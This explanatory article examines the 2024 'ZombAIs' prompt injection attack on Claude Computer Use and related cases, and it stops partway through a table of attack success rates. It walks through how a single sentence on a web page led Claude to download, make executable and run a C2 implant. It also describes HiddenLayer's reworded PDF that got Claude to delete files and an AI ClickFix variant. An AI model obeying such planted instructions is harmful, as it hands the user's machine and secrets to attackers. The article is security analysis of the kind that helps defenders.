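# ZombAIs: the 2024 prompt injection attack on Claude Computer Use

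## What was Claude Computer Use, and what is prompt injection?

In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger put a one-sentence instruction on a web page and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, open the page on a computer it was operating. Claude downloaded the program linked on the page and ran it, which gave Rehberger remote control of the computer. Anthropic had released the software that let Claude operate computers only days earlier.

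Rehberger writes the security blog Embrace The Red, where he tests AI products for weaknesses of this kind. His post about the test, *ZombAIs*, introduced the word "ZombAI" for an AI-operated computer that an attacker has taken over. By 25 October, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) had linked to it in a post also titled *ZombAIs*, describing it as news that should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. To follow the attack, readers need to know a little about what Anthropic had released and about a weakness in language models that researchers had known about for two years.

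### The October 2024 release

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and a public beta of computer use, which let the model operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and said Anthropic was releasing it early to get feedback from developers. Developers used it through Anthropic's API, which lets their programs send requests to the model.

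Until then, developers had generally built special tools for models to use, such as a function that searches one database. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* described computer use as the reverse, with the model adapting to software that people already use. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. A model that can read a screen and click on it can in principle use any program a person can. This is also a security risk, because the model can attempt anything harmful that a person at the keyboard could do.

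Anthropic did not supply the computer. Simon Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, tried the beta on the day of its release and put this point first, because OpenAI's comparable Code Interpreter ran on machines that OpenAI hosted. With Claude Computer Use, the model ran on Anthropic's side and the developer provided the machine, along with an application that passed messages between the two. The documentation from Anthropic sets out the exchange in steps:

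1. The application sends Claude the user's request, for example to save a picture of a cat to the desktop, with a list of the tools that Claude may use.
2. Claude replies with a request to use one of them, such as a click at a certain point on the screen.
3. The application performs that action on the computer and returns the result, which may be a new screenshot or the text that a command printed.
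4. Claude examines the result and either requests another action or writes its final answer.

The cycle repeats without further input from the user until the task is done or the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic calls this the "agent loop". An agent is a model that uses tools in repeated steps to finish a task. Claude sends requests to the application, which operates the machine. In the sample code that Anthropic published, the application runs each request as it arrives, without a person's approval.

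Clicking was the hard part of using a computer, because Claude has to work out from a screenshot how many pixels across and down the target is. Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably. Claude sees the screen as a series of still images, which Anthropic compares to a "flipbook", so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

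Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its 2026 models, describes the same loop, in which the developer's application still carries out every action. Claude can now send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot.

### The demonstration package

Most people who tried the beta in its first days probably used a ready-made package that Anthropic published alongside it. The package started a Linux desktop inside a container, an isolated software environment that limits what its programs can reach on the host computer. Willison launched it with a single command and got a web page with a chat panel on one side and the live desktop on the other. The desktop had ordinary applications, including the Firefox browser.

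Claude had three tools there. One worked the mouse and keyboard and took screenshots, one edited text files, and one ran commands in a shell, a program that lets users control a Linux system by typing. The shell matters most for what followed, because a typed command can search the disk, change a file's permissions or start a program without any clicking. On the first day, Willison had Claude compile and run small programs in the C language and install a missing video tool. Durner, another blogger who looked through the package, quoted its standing instructions to the model, which described the machine as having internet access and told Claude to feel free to install applications.

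Downloading and running software was therefore normal behaviour in this environment. An attacker could start a program by getting Claude to run it, without exploiting a vulnerability in the container or in Firefox.

### How capable the model was

The model was weak at this work by the standards of 2026. The usual benchmark was *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux system, in programs such as browsers, email clients, spreadsheets and image editors. After each task, a script checks the state of the machine to decide whether the agent succeeded. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model the team tested in spring 2024 completed 12.24%.

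The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system in that category. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document for the release, reports that the score rose to 22% when Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps per task instead of 15. Both figures are now out of date, and Anthropic's later guide, *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, calls its newer models "a significant step forward" in computer use.

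Claude's success rate varied by type of task. It was 7.7% on office software and 7.9% on tasks that spanned several applications, but 54.2% on tasks in the operating system itself. The last figure is based on few tasks, and Anthropic's margin of error runs from about 34% to 74%. Still, it suggests that a model that usually failed at office software could be fairly competent at handling files and commands, which are most of what it needed to run a downloaded program in the attack.

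### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in a model's input makes the model act against its user's intent. The term dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described an example by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase, which GPT-3 followed.

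In that example one person typed everything. In the more serious, indirect form, the attacker leaves the instruction in a web page, email or file that the model later reads on someone else's behalf. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on real products, including the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarise the open page. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. Rehberger used this indirect form, and "prompt injection" refers to it from here on.

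As a harmless example of prompt injection, suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a page about growing tomatoes. The page's author has added a line at the bottom asking any AI assistant that reads it to reply with a limerick about snails. The agent opens the page, and the application takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which now has requests from both the user and a stranger. If the model treats the stranger's line as part of the page, it writes the summary, perhaps mentioning the odd line, but if it treats the line as an instruction, it writes the limerick.

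In the second case, no software has malfunctioned in the sense a programmer would normally mean. The user is the victim and may not know that anything on the page was addressed to the model. This differs from a jailbreak, the better-known trick in which the user is the attacker and persuades a model to break its own rules.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the model can do. For a chatbot that only writes text, the worst result is a bad or misleading answer. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that letting a model process text from the web was comparable to letting a computer execute code from unknown authors. When the model has access to a shell, text from the web can lead it to actually execute such code.

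### Why it works

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the contents of a web page all go into this sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), identifies this mixing of trusted instructions and outside data in one "unified input" as the weakness that attackers exploit.

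Markers label the parts of the model's input, showing where the user's turn or a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. With Claude, the application returns each screenshot in a user message, marked as a tool result. But these labels are themselves input that the model may weigh badly, so they can't enforce how it treats each source.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give the most direct evidence of how this goes wrong. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributed a piece of text to. Every training text appeared under each source label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. When the team put text written in the style of a user under the label for tool output, the models' internal activity still largely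 registered it as coming from the user, because the models were identifying the source by how the text sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These measurements require access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for Claude, so they explain the 2024 attack only by extension. The explanation fits that attack, though, because a polite request on a web page sounds much like one from a user.

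Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A database handles commands and data through separate mechanisms, but a language model only predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, but the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data.

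### The confused deputy

David C instead proposes an older comparison, the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate powers that someone tricks into using them on the wrong person's behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by the engineer Norm Hardy about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, so the billing information was lost.

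In Hardy's analysis, the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of permissions from the user who ran it and another from the company that installed it, and it could not specify which set it was using when it opened a file. To fix this, he proposed tying permission to the individual file. The user would give the compiler a token that both identified a file and granted the right to write to it, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

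An agent on the web is in a similar position. The Tymshare user who caused the trouble was a customer with an account, whereas the author of a web page has no relationship with the agent or its user. Yet the agent reads the page while it has access to everything the user has entrusted to it. Hardy could fix his compiler because each request to open a file was a separate event, and he could attach a permission to it. The sentences a language model reads carry no comparable permission, which is why David C considers these models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. In Anthropic's demonstration package, those tools included a shell on a machine with an internet connection.

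An attacker with that kind of access usually wants to keep it. They can do this with an implant, a program on the compromised machine that connects it to a server. In conventional hacking, the server and connection through which the attacker gives the machine orders are called command and control, or C2. Security professionals use the same tools when a client hires them to test its defences. Rehberger chose Sliver, C2 software that is a legitimate open-source testing tool, though TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* notes that criminals often misuse it.

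## What did Rehberger do, and why did Claude obey?

*Embrace The Red*, the blog Rehberger writes as wunderwuzzi, dates his account of the attack to 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the beta. He wanted to know whether text on a web page could get Claude to download malware, run it and connect the computer to a command-and-control (C2) server.

### The demonstration

Rehberger first prepared the attacker's side with Sliver, a tool from the security company Bishop Fox that can produce implants for Windows, macOS and Linux. Sliver made the test realistic, as Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) had reported that both state-backed groups and criminals were using it, partly because defenders had become better at detecting Cobalt Strike, a more popular attack tool. Rehberger started a Sliver server, generated a Linux implant and put the file on a website, but no machines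 had connected to the server yet.

Next he needed a page that would make Claude fetch the file. Claude easily opened web pages by starting Firefox, pasting in the address and looking at the result. On the first try, text on Rehberger's page got Claude to run a shell command. Delivering the implant took longer. In his first couple of attempts, he used the page to try to get Claude to download the file through the shell, but Claude objected that the address was untrusted and the action potentially dangerous.

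Rehberger then tried a simpler method, like those criminals use to trick ordinary people. His new page held a single sentence, which asked "Computer" to download and launch a file. The link to the file was labeled "Support Tool". He gave no reason for the request and didn't present it as coming from the user or Anthropic.

Embrace The Red gives the sequence that followed:

1. Claude clicked the link, and Firefox saved the implant to the disk.
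2. Claude looked for the file in the download folder and could not find it.
3. It ran a shell command to search for the file, and found it.
4. It changed the file's permissions so that Linux would run it as a program.
5. It ran the file.

Rehberger switched to his server and saw that the machine had connected to it. He opened a remote shell on the machine and found the implant in the download folder, which confirmed that he controlled the computer Claude had been operating.

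Security professionals call a computer under an attacker's remote control a zombie. Rehberger introduced "ZombAI" as a joke in the post, then announced in the appendix that he would keep using it. In the abstract of *Agentic ProbLLMs*, his December 2025 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, he says he coined the term. He also applied it to ChatGPT in a January 2025 post. Rehberger's slides (2025) for the congress talk describe how instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory could make it keep fetching new instructions from an attacker, who would then control the chatbot through prompt injection without needing an implant.

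### The steps that Claude added

The page contained an instruction to download a file and launch it. The instruction did not specify where the browser would save the file, what to do if the file was missing, or any change to its permissions. Claude searched for the file and changed its permissions without being told to.

The change of permissions is the more striking of the two. Linux normally refuses to run a newly downloaded file as a program until someone marks it as executable. This small obstacle gives a person a moment to consider whether they want to run the file. Claude treated it as another technical problem to solve to finish the task. When Willison linked to the post the next day, he noted that Claude had "even figured out" that the file needed the change.

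An attacker who exploits a conventional software flaw has to anticipate conditions on the target machine, because the malicious code will fail if a file is in the wrong place. Rehberger only had to state a goal, because Claude could recover from small failures along the way. That ability is most of what makes an agent useful. A more capable agent that is equally likely to obey such a page will be easier to attack, because it will get past more obstacles that the attacker did not foresee.

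### Why Claude accepted one request and refused another

Rehberger had the same aim in the pages Claude refused to obey and the page it obeyed. He wanted the machine to run an unknown program from an unfamiliar website. Claude objected to downloading the program through the shell, but then clicked a link to it in Firefox and used the shell to find it, make it executable and start it.

Claude seems to have been reacting to how dangerous each action looked, not checking who was asking. If it had been checking, it should have refused every version, because none of the requests came from the user. Using a typed command to fetch a file from an unknown address resembles many descriptions of malware, while clicking a link called "Support Tool" resembles routine IT support. The first page fits this reading too, since Claude ran a command for a stranger without objecting until the command looked risky.

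This explanation is an inference from one researcher's account, and it rests on a loose comparison. Rehberger changed the download method and the page's wording at the same time. Models' responses also vary from run to run, and he did not report how often he tried each version, so chance may have played some part.

A study of OpenAI's models by Ye and colleagues makes the inference more plausible, though it did not test Claude. They distinguish two ways a model might resist an injected command. The model might recognise that the text comes from a web page and so has no authority, which would protect it against any wording. It might instead recognise a familiar kind of attack, which would protect it only against attacks that look familiar. The team gave agents a shell and a web page to summarise, and hid in the page a command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded at most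 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the team added other text around the same command, it succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time on every model. The command still came from the web page, so the models cannot have been relying on its source in the first test. The team concluded that current defences depend on recognising known attacks.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) found a similar pattern when the requests came from people instead of web pages. In its tests, agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners, including one that led them to disclose 124 email records. They refused only obviously suspicious requests, such as one to transfer their own configuration files. The agents showed some awareness of whom they were supposed to serve, but this did little to limit what they did for others.

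Rehberger explains Claude's behavior by comparing agents to gullible people. Looking back on the attack in Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, he writes that many agents "really love clicking links" and that indirect prompt injection is usually a form of social engineering, the security term for manipulating people instead of software. According to heise online's *39C3*, he repeated the point about links at the congress and warned that "the model is not a trustworthy actor in your threat model".

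The comparison with people is useful, but it makes the attack seem a little more sophisticated than it was. Social engineers usually invent a pretext, such as an unpaid invoice or a call from the bank, while Rehberger's page had only the two words on its link. Most office workers would hesitate over a page that was blank except for an instruction to download something and launch it. Willison called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". He had expected such attacks but still found it "somewhat jarring" how easy this one was.

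### Whether it counts as prompt injection

Some people doubted that the demonstration showed prompt injection. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, argued on 25 October that Computer Use is designed to follow instructions, so Rehberger had shown only that it would follow dangerous ones. He reasoned that if someone tells an agent to eat poison and it does, nobody has injected anything.

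Miessler changed his mind within days. Unsupervised Learning's *UL NO. 456* (2024), the 29 October issue of his newsletter, explains that he had overlooked Rehberger's request, which was to load the site. Someone who asks for that expects the agent to browse as usual, not install a program. Miessler's revised test compares what the requester expected with what happened. By that test, the same page and actions would not have been prompt injection if Rehberger had told Claude to visit the site and follow any instructions there.

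The objection still points to a weakness in the set-up, which gave Claude no other work to do on the page. Claude loaded the site as asked and found only one sentence. A model in that position might guess that the user had sent it there to follow the instruction. A harder test would have given Claude a real task, such as comparing prices, and placed the same sentence halfway down a page it needed for that task.

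### How much one demonstration can establish

Rehberger attacked only his own machine, using his own malware. He proved that the attack was possible and published a video of the whole attack, but he gave no success rate. He also sent Claude to the hostile page himself, whereas a real attacker would first have to lure an agent there. The screenshot in Willison's post shows a chat panel beside a Firefox window, which is the layout of Anthropic's demonstration package. The implant therefore probably ran inside the package's container, not directly on the host computer.

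Four months later, a team from Columbia University and the University of Maryland published some of the missing numbers. For *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote Reddit posts that directed agents to a website the team controlled. They deliberately made the site look suspicious and offered a program there that they described as a VPN client, software for private internet connections. After landing on one of the posts, Anthropic's agent downloaded and ran the program in 10 out of 10 trials.

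Ten successes in ten trials are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, which would still be alarming. But the task favoured the attacker more than Rehberger's did. The researchers told the agent to download the file, which they described as a VPN client, and connect, so installing software was part of the job. The agent's mistake was to accept the program from an obviously dubious site.

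In another experiment, the team built a fake shop selling a refrigerator and tried to get the agent to enter a credit card number there. It did so in all 10 trials when it arrived through a Reddit post, and in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the shop's address directly. They attributed the difference to agents' trust in established platforms. Rehberger's attack worked without the help of such a platform, as Claude went straight to his page. Claude may have been warier of entering a card number than of opening a "Support Tool". But the refrigerator test is a reason not to assume that any hostile page would have worked as well as his.

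The sentence also worked on a second product. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, from August 2025, Rehberger reused the page on OpenHands, an agent for programmers, and changed only the program behind the link. He asked OpenHands only to visit the website. It downloaded the implant, ran it and connected to his server. OpenHands can run on models from several companies, including Claude, so the result is better evidence of how agents are built than of whether other models share Claude's weakness. The finding was one of many by then. Simon Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) lists 15 reports on AI tools that Rehberger published in the first 15 days of August.

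### HiddenLayer's PDF

The security company HiddenLayer published a test of the same beta on the same day as Rehberger. In *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, Martin (2024) used Anthropic's demonstration package and put the hostile text in a PDF file. The user made a plausible request, asking Claude to open a PDF of set-up instructions in the home directory and set up the user's environment. The instructions included a command that would delete every file on the system.

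Claude noticed that the command was dangerous and stopped. According to Jason Martin, the refusal depended on Claude recognising that the instruction might be dangerous and knowing that it should not carry out dangerous instructions. He rewrote the PDF to get around both. When the user made the same request again, Claude ran the command and deleted the file system.

This comparison is cleaner than Rehberger's because only the text of the PDF changed, while the user's request, the type of file and the effect of the command stayed the same. Neither of Martin's two conditions concerns who wrote the instruction, though a model that treated the PDF's author as having no right to give such orders would have had the same reason to refuse both times.

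Martin's case is slightly less clear than Rehberger's by Miessler's test, because the user did ask Claude to follow the document. But someone who asks for help with a set-up doesn't expect to lose the whole disk. Martin showed one successful run and gave no success rate. HiddenLayer sells a product for detecting such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The attack damaged only the demonstration environment.

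### AI ClickFix

In May 2025, Rehberger tried another attack on Claude, this time using ClickFix, a scam that criminals were already using on people. A web page tells visitors that something is broken, or that they must prove they are human, and gives them instructions for a "fix" that end with pasting a command into their own computer and running it. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) reported campaigns that targeted thousands of devices every day, typically to steal information.

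The scam works by persuading people to take actions that their computers' defences would stop an outsider from taking. To see how an agent would respond, Rehberger built a similar page for Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, with instructions meant for an agent. He sent Claude 3.7 Sonnet to it, a newer model than the one he had attacked in October. Claude clicked the button that copied a command to the clipboard, then opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it. Rehberger tried several variations and reported that nearly all of them worked, and that rewording the page almost eliminated the few refusals.

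The command in this test fetched a script from Rehberger's website through the shell and ran it at once. In October, Claude had balked at downloading through the shell. This time the command was on the clipboard, and Claude might not have examined it before pasting. That may not explain the difference, though, because Rehberger also tried a version with the command in plain sight on the page, and it worked "pretty well" too. The two models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how dangerous an action looks to Claude depends heavily on the page around it, which the attacker writes.

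## What had Anthropic warned, and how did it answer the report?

In its launch material for Claude Computer Use, Anthropic warned of prompt injection, told developers how to reduce the risk, and explained why it was releasing the feature anyway. Rehberger later carried out such an attack and reported it to Anthropic, which closed the report because it had already warned of the risk.

### The warnings at launch

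Anthropic's plainest warning was in a big red "Caution" box, which Willison found on release day in both the API documentation and the instructions for the demonstration package. Anthropic wrote that in some circumstances "Claude will follow commands found in content", such as web pages or images, even against the user's instructions. It suggested isolating Claude from sensitive data and actions.

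In its research post on computer use, Anthropic explained that Claude was at risk of prompt injection because its screenshots may show text that an attacker wrote. Anthropic had avoided this risk during training by giving the model no internet access, "for safety reasons". But the demonstration package included a browser that could open any site.

Anthropic was more reassuring in the model card, where it reported that it had built test sets of prompt injection attacks and trained the new models on hostile exchanges, which made them better at recognising and resisting such attacks. It gave no success rates, so developers could not tell how much better. It also defined prompt injection as an attack by "a malicious user", and described an improvement in how the models handled hostile prompts from users. The training may also have covered hostile text on web pages, which Rehberger used, but Anthropic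 did not mention this in the model card.

Before the release, Anthropic's testers also looked for ways to abuse computer use. The risks they named were creating accounts in bulk, distributing content at scale, getting around age checks and filling in forms abusively. In each case the wrongdoer is the person instructing Claude. Anthropic seems to have set up its own monitoring mainly to catch malicious users, and to have relied on the model's training and developers' precautions against malicious web pages.

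### The case for releasing early

Anthropic drew on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, to argue for releasing computer use early. It placed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at AI Safety Level 2, meaning that it saw no signs of catastrophic risk and considered its existing safeguards sufficient. Models at Levels 3 and 4 would present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. Anthropic therefore judged it better to introduce the feature early and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high".

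Rehberger's demonstration fits this argument fairly well. An outsider found a serious weakness within two days, on his own machine, in a model that still failed at most office tasks. The same weakness in a much more capable, widely used model could have done far more harm.

But the safety levels don't measure how easily a stranger could turn Claude against its user. To assign a level, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or automate software engineering. On cybersecurity, it considered whether computer use would help attackers who use Claude, and concluded that the feature added little to existing tools. An implant on a developer's computer can do the same damage whatever the model's level. The argument supports releasing early to learn, but it doesn't show that the beta was safe to use. Anthropic didn't claim that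 it was, and in the launch announcement it encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

### Testing the precautions against the attack

Anthropic recommended four precautions. The model card gave them in brief, and the current documentation from Anthropic still lists them:

1. Run Claude in a dedicated container or virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with minimal privileges.
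2. Avoid giving the model sensitive data, such as login details.
3. Limit internet access to an allowlist of sites.
4. Ask a person to confirm decisions with real consequences, such as financial transactions.

Rehberger did not report repeating the attack with each precaution in place, so how well the precautions would have worked has to be inferred from the steps he recorded.

Isolation confines an attacker to the container instead of giving them the developer's whole computer, but it would not have prevented the takeover. The implant probably ran inside a container already, and it still connected to Rehberger's server. Minimal privileges would have made little difference, because a user normally needs no special rights to make a file they downloaded executable and run it.

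The container may still hold something worth stealing. The command Willison used to start the demonstration passed his Anthropic API key into the container, so an attacker with a shell there could probably have read the key and run up charges on his account. Embrace The Red's post on AI ClickFix notes that people often forget that an isolated machine may hold secrets, API keys or source code.

Withholding sensitive data also reduces the damage but doesn't stop the attack from working. It conflicts with much of what people want from an agent, because an agent can't file an expense claim or manage a calendar without logging in somewhere. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic explained how to give Claude a username and password but warned that logging in increased the risk of bad outcomes from prompt injection.

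An allowlist could have stopped the attack even if nobody noticed it. Firefox had to load the hostile page and download the implant, and the implant had to reach the C2 server. Blocking any one of these connections would have been enough. The allowlist would need to cover the whole machine, because an implant makes its own connections outside the browser. Rehberger also recommends limiting outbound connections, and gives OpenAI's coding agent Codex as an example.

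Even with an allowlist, an attacker can post instructions on a permitted site, as Li and colleagues did on Reddit, although the implant would still need a permitted route to its server. An allowlist would not have stopped Martin's PDF, which was already on the machine and whose command deleted files without using the network. The bigger problem is that a short list rules out some of the work the feature was for. At launch, Anthropic suggested using Computer Use for "open-ended tasks like research", and developers can't list in advance every site such research will need.

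Human confirmation could have stopped the attack if the person had recognised the danger. Someone who had asked Claude only to open a web page would have had good reason to refuse a request to run a program from the download folder. The earlier requests, to click a link and search for a file, would have looked ordinary.

People also approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Each tester was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command among other requests, and only 143 (13.6%) caught it. Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, though most of those are probably safe. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so people may be more careful on their own machines, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would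 still miss most of them. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

Developers would also have had to add the confirmation step themselves, because Anthropic's sample code ran each request as soon as it arrived. Claude can now send several actions at once, so Anthropic advises developers to put the confirmation step before each action.

### Anthropic's answer

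The only account of Anthropic's answer comes from the slides for Rehberger's December 2025 congress talk. Rehberger says he disclosed the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative" because the disclaimer already highlighted the risk. That label is for reports that contain useful information but don't call for a fix. He also lists a suggestion to restrict API keys to approved internet addresses, and concludes that "customers/developers are on their own".

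Restricting keys to approved addresses, as suggested, would prevent only one consequence of the attack, the use of a stolen key from another computer. An attacker with an implant could still use the key from the compromised machine, whose address is approved.

These are a few lines on a slide, and they don't quote Anthropic. The company does not appear to have commented publicly on the case. In his original post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger mentions no reply, though he credits Anthropic with being "transparent" about the risk.

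Anthropic has handled some of Rehberger's other reports differently. In May 2025, he reported that prompt injection could make Claude Code leak data through commands it ran without asking the developer. Anthropic rated the problem high severity and reported a fix 11 days later. After another of his reports, on the theft of users' private data, Anthropic began to treat such vulnerabilities as reportable, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

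In 2026, Anthropic gave Rehberger an answer much like its one about ZombAIs, after he reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces manual approval with an automatic check. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the reply, that auto mode is "not a security guarantee".

One explanation is that Anthropic distinguishes between gaps in its software and failures of the model's judgement. It could change which commands Claude Code ran without approval, but it had no comparable way to stop Claude from following instructions on a web page.

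### Whether a warning is enough

Rehberger's writing supports part of Anthropic's position. He called the attack an example of a "fundamental design problem" in applications built on language models, which no patch to Claude Computer Use alone would have solved. Two months later, he wrote in *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) that prompt injection had no "deterministic fix", meaning one that works every time. Anthropic could have trained Claude to refuse the exact sentence he used, but this would have protected few people. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (mbgsec, 2025) argues that blocking one prompt creates an illusion of security, because researchers will find another, often on the same day.

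Anthropic had also released an experimental product to developers, who are more likely than most people to understand a warning about containers and allowlists. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley defends Anthropic's similar answer about auto mode, arguing that developers should rely on isolation and network limits for security and that Anthropic is right to tell them so.

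Rehberger objects that this leaves the hard part to customers. In *Trust No AI*, he observed that vendors had all settled on a notice that the model's output was untrustworthy. Writing for Ethiack in 2026, he criticised vendors that "offload responsibility to users". He connected this with the "normalization of deviance", sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations come to see ignoring safety rules as normal when they get away with it. Willison (2025) shared the worry and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic harm.

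The warning also didn't say how easily the attack worked, which was what developers most needed to know. "In some circumstances" could describe a rare failure that takes great skill to cause, or one that takes a single unexplained sentence. A developer who had also read in the model card that Anthropic had trained Claude to resist prompt injection could reasonably have assumed that the failure was rare and hard to cause. Rehberger's report added to the disclaimer by showing how easy the attack was, even though the disclaimer had already named the risk.

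Anthropic could have made the attack harder without solving prompt injection. It could have shipped the demonstration package with a short allowlist, or with a confirmation prompt before Claude ran a downloaded program, and let developers remove these restrictions as needed. Many people keep the default settings, so safer ones would probably have protected more of them than advice in a red box.

Closing the report was defensible as a decision about a bug, since Rehberger had confirmed a limit that Anthropic had already published, but it is harder to defend as a complete response to the risk. The warning was most useful when its readers were the people at risk, as was largely true of developers trying the beta on their own machines. It was less useful to those developers' customers. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told developers to inform end users of the risks and get their consent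 before enabling computer use in a product, but an end user who agrees can't easily check whether the developer has set up an allowlist.

### From beta to general release

By October 2026, computer use was no longer a beta feature on Anthropic's own API. Developers previously had to add a beta header, a line in each request that switched on the unfinished feature. Anthropic still requires the header for older versions of the tool, but not for the current one.

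Anthropic's central warning has barely changed. It still tells developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with its instructions. The advice has changed from "We suggest taking precautions" to "Take precautions". Anthropic has since added automatic screening for prompt injection, but says the four precautions "remain important". When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

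Keeping the warning is honest, but the circumstances that made it a reasonable answer in 2024 have changed. Computer use is no longer experimental, and its users are no longer mainly developers. Anthropic now offers it to Pro and Max subscribers, thezvi reports in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop app for general office work, Claude normally handles files and runs commands inside a virtual machine. But computer use runs outside the virtual machine, on the user's actual computer, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*. Subscribers who want the isolation that Anthropic recommends to developers would have to set it up themselves.

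## How well do Claude's agents resist such attacks now?

When computer use runs on the user's own computer, as it does in Cowork, the user's protection depends mainly on whether Claude follows injected instructions and, if it does, whether anything stops it. Anthropic has worked on both since 2024 and now publishes attack success rates, which it did not do for the October 2024 release. Those rates have fallen a long way, to zero on one recent browsing test, but outside researchers still find attacks that work.

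### The defences added since 2024

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist prompt injection. It puts injected instructions into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. It draws these instructions from a growing library of attacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the attacks come from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, and Anthropic adds any attack that beats a current model to the library and uses it to train later models.

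Training of this kind works best against attacks that resemble known ones, a limit that Ye and colleagues found in OpenAI's models. This gave Anthropic good reason to add defences outside the model. Classifiers that it calls "probes" scan what Claude reads, such as a page or an email. When a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Claude still sees the hostile text and can make the wrong decision about it.

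Another classifier compares each action Claude is about to take, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, with the user's original request, and blocks the action if the two don't match. This can work even when nothing has recognised the injected text as an attack. In 2024, for example, Rehberger asked Claude only to open a page, so launching a downloaded program would have been an obvious mismatch.

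Anthropic calls the combination of probes and action checks "auto mode" and argues that the two layers fail independently, because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. That is plausible when the attacker's goal is very different from the user's request, but less convincing when the two are similar. If a user asks Claude to set up a computer by following a document, as in Martin's PDF test, both classifiers may miss a harmful command in the document because it resembles part of the setup.

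### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has tested Claude separately on computer use and on browsing through its Chrome extension. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Date | Model or product | What the figure counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer use** | | | | |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | About 600 scenarios | 29% | 11% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Single attempts | 17.8% | not given |
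| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | All attempts, 200 per scenario | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Success within 200 attempts | 1 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 scenarios |
| **Browsing** | | | | |
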